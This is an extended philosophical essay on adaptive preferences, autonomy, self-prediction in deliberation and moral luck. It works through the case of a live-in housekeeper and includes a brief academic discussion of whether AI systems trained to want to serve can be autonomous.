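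Ines may be doing the same, but her answer has several other possible explanations. She might have learned something, for example by spending a few weekends in her cousin's flat and finding it cold and lonely. She might be resigned, still preferring a flat but no longer looking at advertisements, in which case her answer to the agency wasn't quite right. Or she might have decided in her first winter that longing for a flat was making her miserable, and set about growing fond of her room by painting it and having friends to tea there. Elster calls this deliberate shaping of one's own wants *character planning*, and he thinks it can be good for autonomy. He observes that planners tend to praise what they can have, while people like the fox belittle what they can't have, often more than their situation requires.

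People can adapt to a condition and feel better without forming an adaptive preference for it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, notes that people who have adapted to a permanent colostomy would still prefer to live without one.

Enoch also thinks that philosophers often forget to ask what an adaptive preference is a preference *over*. He imagines a teenager who would most like to compose great music, would next like to be a philosopher, and would least like to be a lawyer. She discovers she isn't talented enough to compose and chooses philosophy over law. Her preferences haven't adapted, since she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to believe she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. She also isn't adapting if she changes her mind because she learns that composers have miserable lives, since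 she is responding to a fact about composing. A fox can give up the grapes because the climb is dangerous and still believe they are sweet.

The agency therefore asked Ines about the right comparison, but it forgot to mention the rent. If she said no because she couldn't pay for a flat and also save for a restaurant, her preference isn't adaptive in Enoch's sense. He makes the same point about Mill's example of a Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife. She may only prefer this to staying single in a community that looks down on single women, and that preference could be sensible. An observer may find it very hard to discover whether she also prefers it to an equal marriage somewhere else.

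Enoch thinks that if Ines really has adapted, she is irrational in one respect. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money may be a reason to get yourself to believe it, but it isn't evidence about the stars. In the same way, Ines will be more comfortable if she stops wanting a flat, but her comfort doesn't make flats any less desirable. Adapting may still be sensible overall, and for people living under oppression it may be a way to survive. Enoch also denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference any less the agent's own. If an adapted preference is less her own, that must be because of how she acquired it or what she prefers.

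### Four diagnoses

Elster thought adaptation undermines autonomy, but he defined autonomy only as what remains after removing the desires that bad mechanisms have produced. Colburn objects that this is circular. He also argues that being unconscious can't be the whole problem with adaptation, since people don't consciously decide to get hungry or sleepy either.

Colburn himself holds that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An agent does not decide for herself if her commitments result from *covert influence*, which is influence that can explain them only while she is unaware of it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers then want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If they find out about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting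 ice cream, or they may disown the craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. The fox is in the same position, since he couldn't go on believing the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they are out of reach. Character planning is different because Ines can describe how she came to like her room and still like it.

So the agency can tell Ines what it suspects and see whether she still prefers living in. If she does, that is some evidence that the preference is her own, but it isn't conclusive, because people are quick to find reasons for liking what they can't change.

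Covert influence is also common where nobody worries about it. A man may love his home town because he grew up there, but sincerely believe he loves it because it is the prettiest town in the country. It would be odd to doubt his authority over where to live. Open influence raises a more serious problem. A woman who always eats last may say cheerfully that her mother taught her to and that women in her village have always done it. She has hidden nothing from herself. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of deciding for oneself, so he can agree that something is wrong here, but he doesn't say what.

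Enoch thinks a preference formed under constraints is not autonomous when injustice has shaped it. In his main example, a young woman in a very conservative society malnourishes herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. He argues that her preference is not autonomous because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. She may have *sovereignty*, the final say over what she eats, but she lacks *nonalienation*, living by commitments that are really her own. Aesop's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, is in his view only irrational, because nobody was obliged to give him grapes. If the grapes had been the fox's and someone had taken them away, his new preference would lack autonomy too.

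An injustice in the history of a preference doesn't always make the preference less autonomous. If kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano, and he still loves playing after his release, Enoch thinks his love of the piano may be fully autonomous. The kidnapping caused it only incidentally, as a long illness in a room with a piano might have. For an injustice to reduce autonomy, Enoch requires the preference to respond to the unjust circumstances as unjust, though he admits that he can't make this condition precise. On his account, such a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in producing it. A person can also make the preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

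Some cases are awkward for this account. Suppose an employer cheats a woman of her wages and she becomes a union organiser as a result. She is responding to the injustice as an injustice, much more directly than the malnourished woman is, but it would be strange to call her commitment less autonomous than her brother's interest in stamps. Enoch could plausibly answer that she has made the commitment her own, but then how she took it up matters at least as much as what caused it. Now suppose a woman in another village eats last because of a custom that began in a drought and wrongs nobody. If she has no inner conflict about it, Enoch's account allows that her preference may have no autonomy deficit. It is hard to see why her life is more her own than that of the woman in his example. She does differ in having nobody to complain about, but that seems to be a difference in who is to blame.

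Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader pay more attention to what people come to prefer. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't think of themselves as malnourished or feel angry about the water. Afterwards they asked the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to what a government owes them, and proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

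In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader defines the preferences that should concern public institutions as those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions that were bad for it, and that there is reason to think she might change if she examined them and had better conditions. Khader doesn't infer that the person lacks autonomy, so two of Enoch's objections to judging autonomy by content don't apply to her. Enoch objects that one can use unjust means to give someone a *good* preference, and that a person could autonomously prefer almost anything in some setting. Even if both are true, malnutrition is still bad for a woman who prefers it.

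Khader's definition would require the agency to look at Ines's room as well as her psychology. If the room is warm and has a lock, her preference for it may be harmless wherever it came from, but if living in means that her employer wakes her at two in the morning to make sandwiches, her preference is more worrying. It is hard to say who should decide what flourishing is. Khader keeps the standard low and wants people from different cultures to work it out together, which makes disagreement less likely but doesn't settle any that remains.

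Others think that adaptation itself is not a problem. Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that an agent may give an adaptive preference the same weight in her decisions as any other. Everyone adapts to some extent, and people who never did would spend their lives wanting things they could not have, such as to be astronauts. Dorsey, whose earlier work raised the problem of status-quo bias, argues in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017) that some adaptive preferences are suspect, but because of some other feature that non-adaptive preferences could also have.

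This seems right about what makes a preference bad. The deaf singer's love of pottery came from adapting, and nothing is wrong with it. But adaptation can be a useful warning sign. If everyone in a household wants exactly what its head allows, a visitor has a reason to look more closely, even if he finds nothing wrong.

### Tests of whether a want is one's own

Philosophers have also proposed tests of ownership that apply to wants of any origin. Harry Frankfurt's test, from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), is whether the person endorses the want. People have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. On Frankfurt's view, if he takes the drug anyway, he is moved against his will, so his taking it is a poor guide to what he stands for.

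The test does badly when the same pressure has produced both the desire and its endorsement. Enoch's malnourished woman may want to go hungry, be glad that she wants to, and have no conflicting desire. He thinks this makes her less autonomous, not more. Marilyn Friedman's case, which Colburn discusses, is a bigger problem for Frankfurt. A wife who has learned to value obedience doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong higher-order desire to be rid of such disobedient wants. If endorsement decides which desire is really hers, it is the desire to obey, yet most people would suspect that her reluctance to wash up is more genuine. Colburn suggests that the higher-order desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with no room for independent women, and asks why desires about desires should have any special authority.

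John Christman therefore looks at the history of a desire. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed roughly that a desire is the agent's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, as long as she could reflect on the matter properly. This test handles the cinema case well, because most people would object to the hidden frames as soon as they heard of them, even if they were still hungry. It works less well for someone who has learned to approve of her own training. The malnourished woman passes if she thinks her mother was right to raise her as she did. Christman has accepted that oppression can be compatible with autonomy, which Enoch finds surprising. The test can also fail people it ought to pass. After thirty years, a violinist's desire to play is surely his own, but he might fail the test because he is ashamed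 that he took up the instrument only to annoy his brother and wishes it had happened some other way.

On some theories of *relational autonomy*, which hold that autonomy depends partly on an agent's relations with other people, it matters how she responds when others question her. Andrea Westlund's "Selflessness and Responsibility for Self" (2003) asks whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when someone challenges them. Two women might both put their husbands first. When asked why, one can only repeat what her husband thinks, even when pressed. The other says that she has seen couples argue about everything and would rather live this way, and she can say what would make her stop. Both may wholeheartedly endorse putting their husbands first, so endorsement doesn't capture the difference between them, but Westlund's test does.

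But a woman might defend her own subordination with great skill because her school drilled her in the arguments, and Enoch doubts that Westlund's test can deal with oppression that deep. We might also mistake silence for an inability to answer. If Ines has learned that people who question her usually want something from her, she may shrug when a stranger from the agency asks why she likes living in. Westlund partly allows for this by requiring an agent to be ready to answer only legitimate challenges, which not everyone is in a position to make.

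Paul Benson's test concerns the agent's opinion of herself. In "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), he imagines a nineteenth-century woman whose husband, a physician, sincerely tells her that her passionate temperament is a mental illness. She trusts him and the medicine of the day. She can still reason and act on her desires, but she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. Benson says she has lost a kind of freedom, a loss that neither Frankfurt nor Christman can easily explain, because she may accept both her new desires and the respectable medical reasons behind them.

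Self-worth is less useful for deciding whether a particular want is a person's own. Ines might think too little of herself ever to dare ask for a loan, yet the restaurant could still be what she most clearly wants for herself. Someone with high self-worth may also be wrong about her position. Hill's deferential wife is proud of the way she lives, so she might pass Benson's test even though she doesn't understand her rights.

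Marina Oshana, in "Personal Autonomy and Society" (1998), goes further and argues that a contented slave lacks autonomy however well he reasons and however sincerely he chose his position, because someone else controls his life. Like Berlin's point about the contented slave, this seems right about whether he is free to run his life. But his wish to be near his children, for example, could still be his own.

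Each test detects a different fault, and a want that fails one may pass the others. So it would be a mistake to choose one test and dismiss the views of everyone who fails it. If Ines endorses living in but can't explain why, someone could give her time and ask again. If she explains it well but assumes throughout that a housekeeper doesn't deserve a door that locks, that assumption is the problem, and it may have little to do with whether she lives in or has her own flat.

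### Whether such tests silence people

In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. The women complain that veils are hot and awkward and that seclusion limits their education, but they also value the respectability it brings and know what they would lose by refusing. They are bargaining with the people and customs that constrain them. Narayan therefore rejects two pictures that outsiders tend to have of such a woman, as a prisoner who veils only because others force her to, or as a dupe who believes everything her culture tells her about veiling. An outsider who classes the women's preferences as adaptations will also overlook their complaints and their bargaining.

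Khader adds that theories of damaged autonomy can lead us to mistake problems in people's circumstances for psychological ones. Someone who believes a hungry woman's will is defective may send her to a workshop on self-esteem when she needs food and an income. People also rarely adapt in every part of their lives. A woman may accept less food than her brothers but argue fiercely about her daughter's schooling.

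Enoch considers the charge that his theory insults the people it describes. He answers that the fault lies in a woman's situation, not in her, and that she can be fully an agent, possibly a responsible one, even when her preference lacks autonomy. He adds that he is asking which claims are true, not proposing that anyone say them to her. This answers the charge of insult, but it doesn't fully address Narayan's worry that officials and charities will use such a theory to discount answers they don't like.

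They might do quite a lot with Enoch's. He argues that if injustice has produced a preference, the usual autonomy-based reason not to interfere with the resulting choice becomes weaker and may disappear. He supports this by considering help. You have reason to help a friend with his own slightly foolish project, because it is part of the life he is making. You have less reason of this kind to help if people who wronged him gave him the project. Enoch calls the conclusion dangerous himself, and limits it in several ways:

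- A preference's lack of autonomy is not itself a reason to interfere. It only removes one reason against doing so.
- The conclusion doesn't apply to people who are choosing the best of some bad options. Taking away a woman's best option because her options are bad would add to the injury.
- Interference often fails and does other damage, which counts against it whoever's preference it is.
- It is very hard to tell an adapted preference from a bargain, and finding out may require questions that nobody has a right to ask.

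Whether anyone may overrule such a person is a separate question. But a doubtful preference can be useful even if it isn't decisive. Suppose the agency strongly suspects that Ines has adapted. Its staff still learn from her answer that living out has drawbacks they may not have thought of, and her reasons may show that she is afraid of the night bus or that the cook is her only friend. These details are evidence about what would be good for her, even if her preference itself carries less weight than that of someone with more options.

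The natural response is to add options and leave the present one open. The agency could campaign for visas that let workers live where they like, and could find Ines a room to try for a month. If she comes back and says she prefers the house, the staff have much better evidence that she does. If she stays in the new room, nobody has overruled her. Enoch similarly thinks that a state may have failed a woman before she faces the choice to go hungry, because it should have prevented the conditions that shaped her preference. He also points out that people consent to one thing rather than another. Ines may accept living in rather than going home, but that doesn't give anyone permission to deny her a third option.

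Adding options isn't always enough. The woman whose parents taught her that study wasn't for girls may leave the university place unused and conclude that she was right. She may need to meet women like her who took such a place, or to talk the question over for a year. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds only after the programme arrived, and a sceptic could say that it replaced one set of implanted wants with another. Colburn's idea of covert influence helps answer this objection. An organiser can tell the women that she is informing them about clean water and asking what they would do with it without spoiling the effect, whereas advertisers who work on unconscious associations usually can't explain what they are doing without spoiling it.

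### Wants that somebody else installed

Manipulation, unlike most oppressive customs, has a single designer. Philosophers use imaginary cases of it to test whether a want's history matters in itself. In a case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is an industrious academic and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean uses hypnosis to make Beth Ann's psychological twin. Both women now love their work and endorse loving it, so they do equally well on Frankfurt's test. Most readers nevertheless think that Ann is autonomous and that Beth has lost much of her autonomy, at least for now.

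Mele's explanation is that the dean *compelled* Beth to have her new values by bypassing her ability to control her own mental life and leaving her with values she can't in practice get rid of. If he had instead spent a month arguing with her about the joys of scholarship, she could have weighed his arguments and rejected them.

Upbringing makes this distinction harder to keep. Children don't choose their first values and can't yet weigh the case for them. Derk Pereboom built an argument from such similarities in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In his first case, neuroscientists control a man's reasoning from moment to moment so that he commits a murder. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life. In the third, a strict home and community train him to reason selfishly, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom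 finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make the man responsible in one but not the other, and concludes that the man is responsible in none of them. The argument concerns moral responsibility, which Enoch keeps separate from the kind of autonomy that makes a life one's own, but one could use the same cases to test autonomy.

One can also read the series backwards, starting with the confidence that ordinary people make some of their values their own. A difference of degree can matter a great deal. Most parents who teach a child to love the family shop also teach her to read, let her meet other children, and put up with her when she says at fifteen that she hates shops. They leave her with many other wants and the means to revise her love of the shop. Parents who keep a child from school and friends so that she will never think of leaving are closer to the dean, even if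 they never use hypnosis.

Some philosophers have asked the same question about artificial agents. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defended designing robots with human-like intelligence to want to serve human ends. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that this would impair their autonomy. He assumes that the systems have moral standing and are about as cognitively sophisticated as people. He also assumes that they enjoy serving, could leave whenever they liked, and have never wanted anything else, so nobody forces them to serve or overwrites any earlier desires.

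Bales gives two main reasons. The first is that such a servant wants to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room, and all its other wants also depend on what humans want. He thinks an agent whose reasons all derive from someone else's desires fails to respond to its own value, and so lacks self-respect. The second is the origin of the servant's desire to serve. On Mele's account, the maker has compelled the servant to have this desire, because it has no other desires that could lead it to change. Bales prefers to say that a maker who directs another agent's will toward his own wishes shows disrespect for its agency. This also explains why ordinary parents don't usually impair their children's autonomy, and why physics doesn't impair anyone's.

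Petersen compares robots designed to want to serve to labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving. Bales replies that a labrador wants many things besides fetching, and still wants to fetch long after its owner wants to stop. A harder objection is that the servant can't complain, since without the desire to serve it would never have existed. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life. His conclusion is about whether to create willing servants, and he deliberately leaves open how to treat them once they exist.

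In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a more permissive view of training. They argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person in Rawls's political sense, if it had a sense of justice and could form, revise and pursue its own idea of a good life. They don't think present systems qualify. They reject the objection that nothing could be good for an agent without feelings, arguing that agents are the authority on what is good for them and that it would be paternalistic to dismiss such an agent's view of its good simply because it isn't sentient. They answer the worry that its makers would have trained it to hold that view by arguing that education and culture also limit what people find appealing, yet people can still revise their ideas of a good life, sometimes with great effort. If an artificial agent can do the same, they argue, requiring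 more independence of it would set a standard too demanding for humans as well.

The two positions are closer than they look. Bales accepts that makers can give a system desires without impairing its autonomy, provided the desires are wide-ranging and it can shed many of them. The servant he objects to can't in practice shed its desire to serve, so it probably lacks the capacity for revision that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require. The two sides disagree more about a system that could revise its aims, has thought about them, and still says that serving is good for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have reason to accept its word. Bales could object, as he does about the deferential wife, that its whole purpose still comes from other people's wishes.

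The system's word would be better evidence if its makers had left it able to give a different answer. A maker who wants willing servants will train them until they say they are willing, so what they say shows little about whether serving is good for them. Ines's employer has less control over what she wants. She already had a mother, a cousin and a wish for a flat when she arrived, and she can compare her present life with the one she had before.

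## What it means to gamble on one's own choices

Whatever has shaped Ines's wants, she has to act on them, and her future depends partly on what she chooses next. Suppose her contract is up for renewal, and a support worker who has seen many housekeepers face this decision tells her, "You'll renew. Nearly everyone does." Even if he is right, it would be odd for Ines to stop thinking about whether to renew because of his forecast, or to count it as a reason to renew.

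People can gamble on what they will choose or on whether a choice will prove right. Ines makes the first gamble when she pays for a cookery course that will be wasted unless she keeps saving for the restaurant. She makes the second if she gives up a safe life for the restaurant and thinks only its success could justify doing so. An agent who predicts her own conduct poorly may still be entitled to make either gamble, as long as she bears the losses.

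### Betting on a choice while making it

An *act credence* is the probability that an agent, while still deciding, assigns to her choosing an option. Spohn (1977) held that a good quantitative model of decision should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi summed up a similar view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that someone who is still choosing can't be certain that she will or won't take a given option. This is plausible, because an agent who is certain she will renew seems to have finished deciding. The strong thesis is that she can't assign her options any probabilities at all. This is more surprising, since Ines could easily say that she will probably renew.

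The main argument for the strong thesis is about bets. Normally a person's bets show how likely she thinks an event is. If Ines will risk 3 to win 1 by betting that it will rain tomorrow, she must think rain is at least 75 per cent likely. In general, a bet that pays *w* if an event happens and costs *s* if it doesn't is worth taking only if her credence in the event is above *s*/(*w* + *s*).

Now suppose the bet is on her own leaving. Renewing is worth 10 to her and leaving is worth 8. Someone offers her a bet that pays *w* if she leaves and costs *s* if she renews, which gives her four options:

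| | Leave | Renew |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 8 + *w* | 10 − *s* |
| Refuse the bet | 8 | 10 |

She has no reason to take the bet and then renew, or to refuse it and then leave. She therefore compares 8 + *w* with 10, and should take the bet only if *w* is more than 2, whatever *s* is. If *w* is 3 and *s* is 297, she should take it. By the usual rule, this would show that she is at least 99 per cent sure she will leave. If *w* is 1.9 and *s* is 0.1, she should refuse, which would show that she is at most 5 per cent sure. She could receive both offers on the same afternoon, so her willingness to bet doesn't measure her credence.

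The argument assumes that the value of the bet simply adds to the value of the act, and that Ines will leave if she decides to. It also assumes that a person has a credence only if some bet could reveal it. Rabinowicz points out that it further assumes Ines is certain she will act rationally once she has taken the bet. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that she will renew anyway, out of habit. The bet that pays 3 and costs 297 is then worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−287), or −18.8, and she would be foolish to take it. So the size of the possible loss matters after all. Rabinowicz adds that if Ines can work out which act is rational, and is certain she will act rationally, then she is certain what she will do, which even the weak thesis rules out.

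Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that if taking the bet and leaving is really one of her options, she can choose both together and has no room to doubt that she will leave. If she does have doubts, she isn't yet in control of whether she leaves, and she is predicting rather than deliberating. This is a fair answer if she settles both matters at once. But she might take the bet on Monday and not have to sign the contract until Friday. She could be sure on Monday that she will leave if she decides to, without being sure what she will decide.

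Levi also argues that an agent should not assign her options credences that determine how she bets, because if she did, only the best options would be available to her. Ines prefers to renew, so she should be willing to pay 5 for a ticket that pays back 5 if she renews, because she can renew and lose nothing. If her bets measure her credence, she must be certain that she will renew. Levi holds that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't take it, so renewing would be the only option available to her. Principles of rational choice could then never tell her to avoid something she might otherwise do. Levi doesn't think she would contradict herself by having act credences of some other kind, only that they would be useless to her in deciding.

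Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, Ines's willingness to renew and buy the ticket doesn't show that she would buy it if she had any doubt about renewing. One can also question Levi's premise about availability, since a dinner guest may be certain that he won't insult his host even though nothing prevents him.

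Rabinowicz accepts that offering someone a bet on her own act can change how likely she is to do it, so betting can't measure her credence in the usual way. He concludes that the measure is at fault. A hot thermometer warms a thimbleful of water, but the water already had a temperature. He also describes a deal that would not affect her motives. Ines agrees to a fixed price for a bet on her leaving, with no idea whether the other party will require her to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 100 if she leaves, and she thinks this 30 per cent likely. If she judges such deals by their worst expected result, she will agree only to a price of 30. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about what the other party will require.

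Spohn argues more simply that act credences have no use. Ines should do whatever she likes best, however likely she is to do it. Rabinowicz replies that even useless credences would do no harm, and that these have some uses. If Ines finds an option unattractive and thinks she is very unlikely to take it, she can spend less time considering it. Act credences also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a story philosophers call "Death in Damascus", a man believes that Death has accurately predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will meet him there. As he becomes more inclined to flee to Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so he would rather stay in Damascus. But once he is inclined to stay, he thinks Death is more likely to be in Damascus.

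### Why a forecast doesn't answer the question

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, also rejects the strong thesis. One of his reasons is that it would leave gaps in people's credences whenever they deliberated, which would cause trouble for standard theories of probability and rational belief. Suppose that on Monday Ines thinks it 70 per cent likely that she will renew on Friday. If the strong thesis is true, this credence disappears when she starts to deliberate on Friday morning, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. Hájek also thinks it strange that onlookers could have a credence about her choice when she couldn't, since she usually has more evidence than they do. In one of his cases, you know a lot about somebody's options and have formed a view of what she will choose when you discover that she is you. It would be odd if your view then vanished.

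Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is now thinking over. Reporting that she is 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. Someone deciding what to do is also partway through making up her mind.

This alone would explain only why act credences are hard to maintain. Liu and Price's main argument comes from Richard Moran's work on *transparency*. If someone asks Ines whether she believes it's raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks her what she is going to do, and she hasn't decided, she considers the reasons for each option. Liu and Price give the example of a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether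 he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. But if both questions are about today, the second only repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding whether to have toast.

Liu and Price accept that a guest could carry a phone that predicts his breakfast, or remember what he thought his chances were before he began to deliberate. Anyone can call these predictions his credences. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they argue that much of the dispute is about words like "credence". Frank Ramsey, who defined credences through bets in the 1920s, thought that whether to do something now is not "an intellectual problem" for the person deciding. James Joyce disagrees with Levi and thinks agents do have act credences, because he counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief. But Joyce also holds that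 a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

That shared conclusion matters more to Ines than what anyone calls a credence. She can learn something from the support worker's forecast. For example, if most housekeepers renew because those who left couldn't find other work, that is evidence about how good leaving is. But the fact that she will probably renew is not in itself a reason to renew. As the person deciding, she has an authority that he lacks, even if he is much better at predicting her. Every agent has this authority over herself when she makes up her mind, however badly she does it.

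### Weakness as a fact and as a choice

People have trouble with decisions that they may fail to carry out. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova borrows an example from Berislav Marušić in which someone is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will stick to the training, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Yet people make decisions like this whenever they marry or give up smoking.

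Vavova compares this runner with one who never breaks resolutions but has to win a place in the race by lottery, with a 30 per cent chance. The two have the same odds, but the first runner can decide to keep training, while nobody can decide to win a lottery. Vavova thinks the first runner would be mistaken to treat her own persistence as a lottery draw, and that this mistake might help to bring about her failure. The opposite mistake is to treat something hard as easy, as a heavy smoker does if he tries to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help him. Vavova therefore thinks that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't exclude it. The runner should use her record to learn how difficult the training will be, but not wait to see whether she is one of the 30 per cent.

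Vavova is less sure how confident the runner should be. She suggests that someone whose success is up to her might reasonably be more confident than the statistics imply. This is hard to accept, because it was also up to the runner whether she kept her earlier resolutions, and she broke most of them. Vavova also suggests that the runner should treat the 30 per cent figure as less reliable than the lottery odds. That is more plausible, since she can do something different this time, such as joining a running club. But then her chances improve because of the club, and reminding herself that she is free wouldn't have the same effect.

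Marušić goes further in "Promising against the Evidence" (2013) and *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He argues that if doing something is up to you, you can rationally believe you will do it because you have good reason to, even if the evidence suggests you may well fail. A bride who knows the divorce rate still promises that she will stay, not that she probably will, because she treats staying as her decision. Critics see this as wishful thinking. Marušić can answer that wishful thinking is believing something because you want it to be true, when wanting it doesn't make it true, whereas deciding to do something usually helps make it true that you will. This answer is good for what a person can do now, but less convincing for what she must do every morning for a year, because deciding today doesn't make her get out of bed months later.

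Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, from "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), has the same weakness. He is the best person to review a certain book, and the best thing he could do is accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, someone else would review the book reasonably well. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline. Philosophers call their view *actualism*, because it judges an option by what the agent would actually do after taking it. According to the rival view, *possibilism*, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

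Both views have an awkward result. Under possibilism, Procrastinate ought to accept the review, even though accepting will lead to no review at all. Under actualism, he is excused from a task because he is lazy, and he could get out of most of his duties by being lazy enough. An actualist can reply that he still ought to accept *and* write the review, so he is open to criticism for not doing both. She denies only that he ought to accept when he won't write it.

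Suppose Ines's cousin offers to lease a small shop for her restaurant if she sends money every month for a year. If she sends it, she will have her restaurant sooner. If she stops halfway, her cousin will be left paying the rent. Ines has started ten savings plans and kept three. It would be strange for her to say "I'd only stop paying in April", as if that weren't up to her, but it would also be irresponsible to accept without considering that she might stop.

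Ines can decide now whether to accept and whether to set up an automatic payment, but not whether she will cancel the payment in April. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that the ban on assigning credences to one's own acts is best understood as covering only acts that the agent can perform now. Ramsey thought that people could predict their own later acts, though only by "dissociating one's future self". People do this when they ask a friend to hide the biscuits. Ines can use her record today to estimate what she will do in April and to make it harder for herself to stop paying, but in April the same record will give her no reason to stop.

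Her cousin's position is different, because it isn't up to her cousin whether Ines keeps paying. Vavova reports Marušić's view that people disrespect someone close to them if they treat her promises only as evidence about her behaviour. Perhaps a good cousin would trust Ines more than a bank would. But her cousin will have to pay the rent if Ines stops, so Ines should mention the seven failed plans before anyone signs the lease.

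Records like hers can also be misleading when other people helped cause the failures. Vavova considers a woman who wants to be a philosopher and knows that women hold an estimated 16.6 per cent of full-time jobs in the subject. Some of the women who left preferred other work, but others may have left because of discrimination or isolation. Even a student who decides not to give up can't control whether a department will treat her fairly. Similarly, if three of Ines's savings plans failed because her employer withheld her wages, the failures are not evidence that she lacks willpower. If he is likely to do it again, though, they may still be evidence that her next plan will fail.

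### Gauguin's gamble

Even if Ines keeps every payment going, the restaurant may fail. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams used a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin's life to ask whether success or failure could determine whether someone was right to take such a risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams's Gauguin is reasonably happy with his family and feels responsible for them, but he leaves them in serious difficulty and moves to a South Sea island, hoping to become a great painter. Williams claimed that only success could justify this choice. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, notes that Williams put this carefully, saying that success would give Gauguin a *basis* for thinking he was justified, which he would lack if he failed.

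Williams distinguished two ways of failing. If Gauguin drowns on the voyage out, or injures his hand so badly that he never paints again, his failure is *extrinsic*, since it comes from outside the project and he never finds out whether he could have become a great painter. The accident leaves him without a justification but doesn't prove him wrong. If he arrives safely, paints for years and turns out not to be good enough, his failure is *intrinsic*. This does prove him wrong, because the project depended on a gift he didn't have.

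Gauguin can't know beforehand that he will succeed. He may have some evidence of talent, but he can't tell how far it will develop or whether the island will help or distract him. Williams also thought that success would change the point of view from which Gauguin judged his decision. He would look back on it as someone who had built his life around painting and found much of its meaning in his work. When he decides to leave, he can only imagine that point of view.

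Lang gives several reasons to doubt that Williams simply thought great paintings were worth an abandoned family. One is Williams's use of Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Vronsky in Tolstoy's novel. Williams suggests that she too could have had a basis for thinking herself justified if her life with Vronsky had gone well, although it would have produced no art. Williams also thinks it matters whether Gauguin failed because he drowned or because he lacked talent, which would make no difference if only the paintings mattered.

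Ines's restaurant would fail intrinsically if customers tried her food and didn't come back, and extrinsically if the government changed the visa rules a month after she opened and she had to leave the country. People with insecure legal status and no savings are more exposed to extrinsic failure. They may lose everything without learning whether they were right about themselves, and onlookers will often assume they were wrong.

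### Facts, evidence and hindsight

Critics can argue that Williams's claim is either trivial or false. If whether a choice was justified depends on all the facts, including how things turned out, then success can obviously make a difference. For example, a woman who eats a wild mushroom that turns out to be harmless has not done anything bad for her. Williams's claim is then trivial, and the Gauguin example isn't needed to show it. If justification depends on the evidence the agent had, the claim is false, because someone who ate the mushroom without checking what it was acted foolishly, even if she enjoyed it.

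The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the evidence-based view that we should judge Gauguin's decision by the signs of talent he had and by what he could reasonably expect to happen to his family. Later success wouldn't make the decision rational if he had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, nor would failure make it irrational if he had good reason to think the move gave him a fair chance. Susan Mendus similarly thinks that even a Gauguin who failed could believe it had been worth trying.

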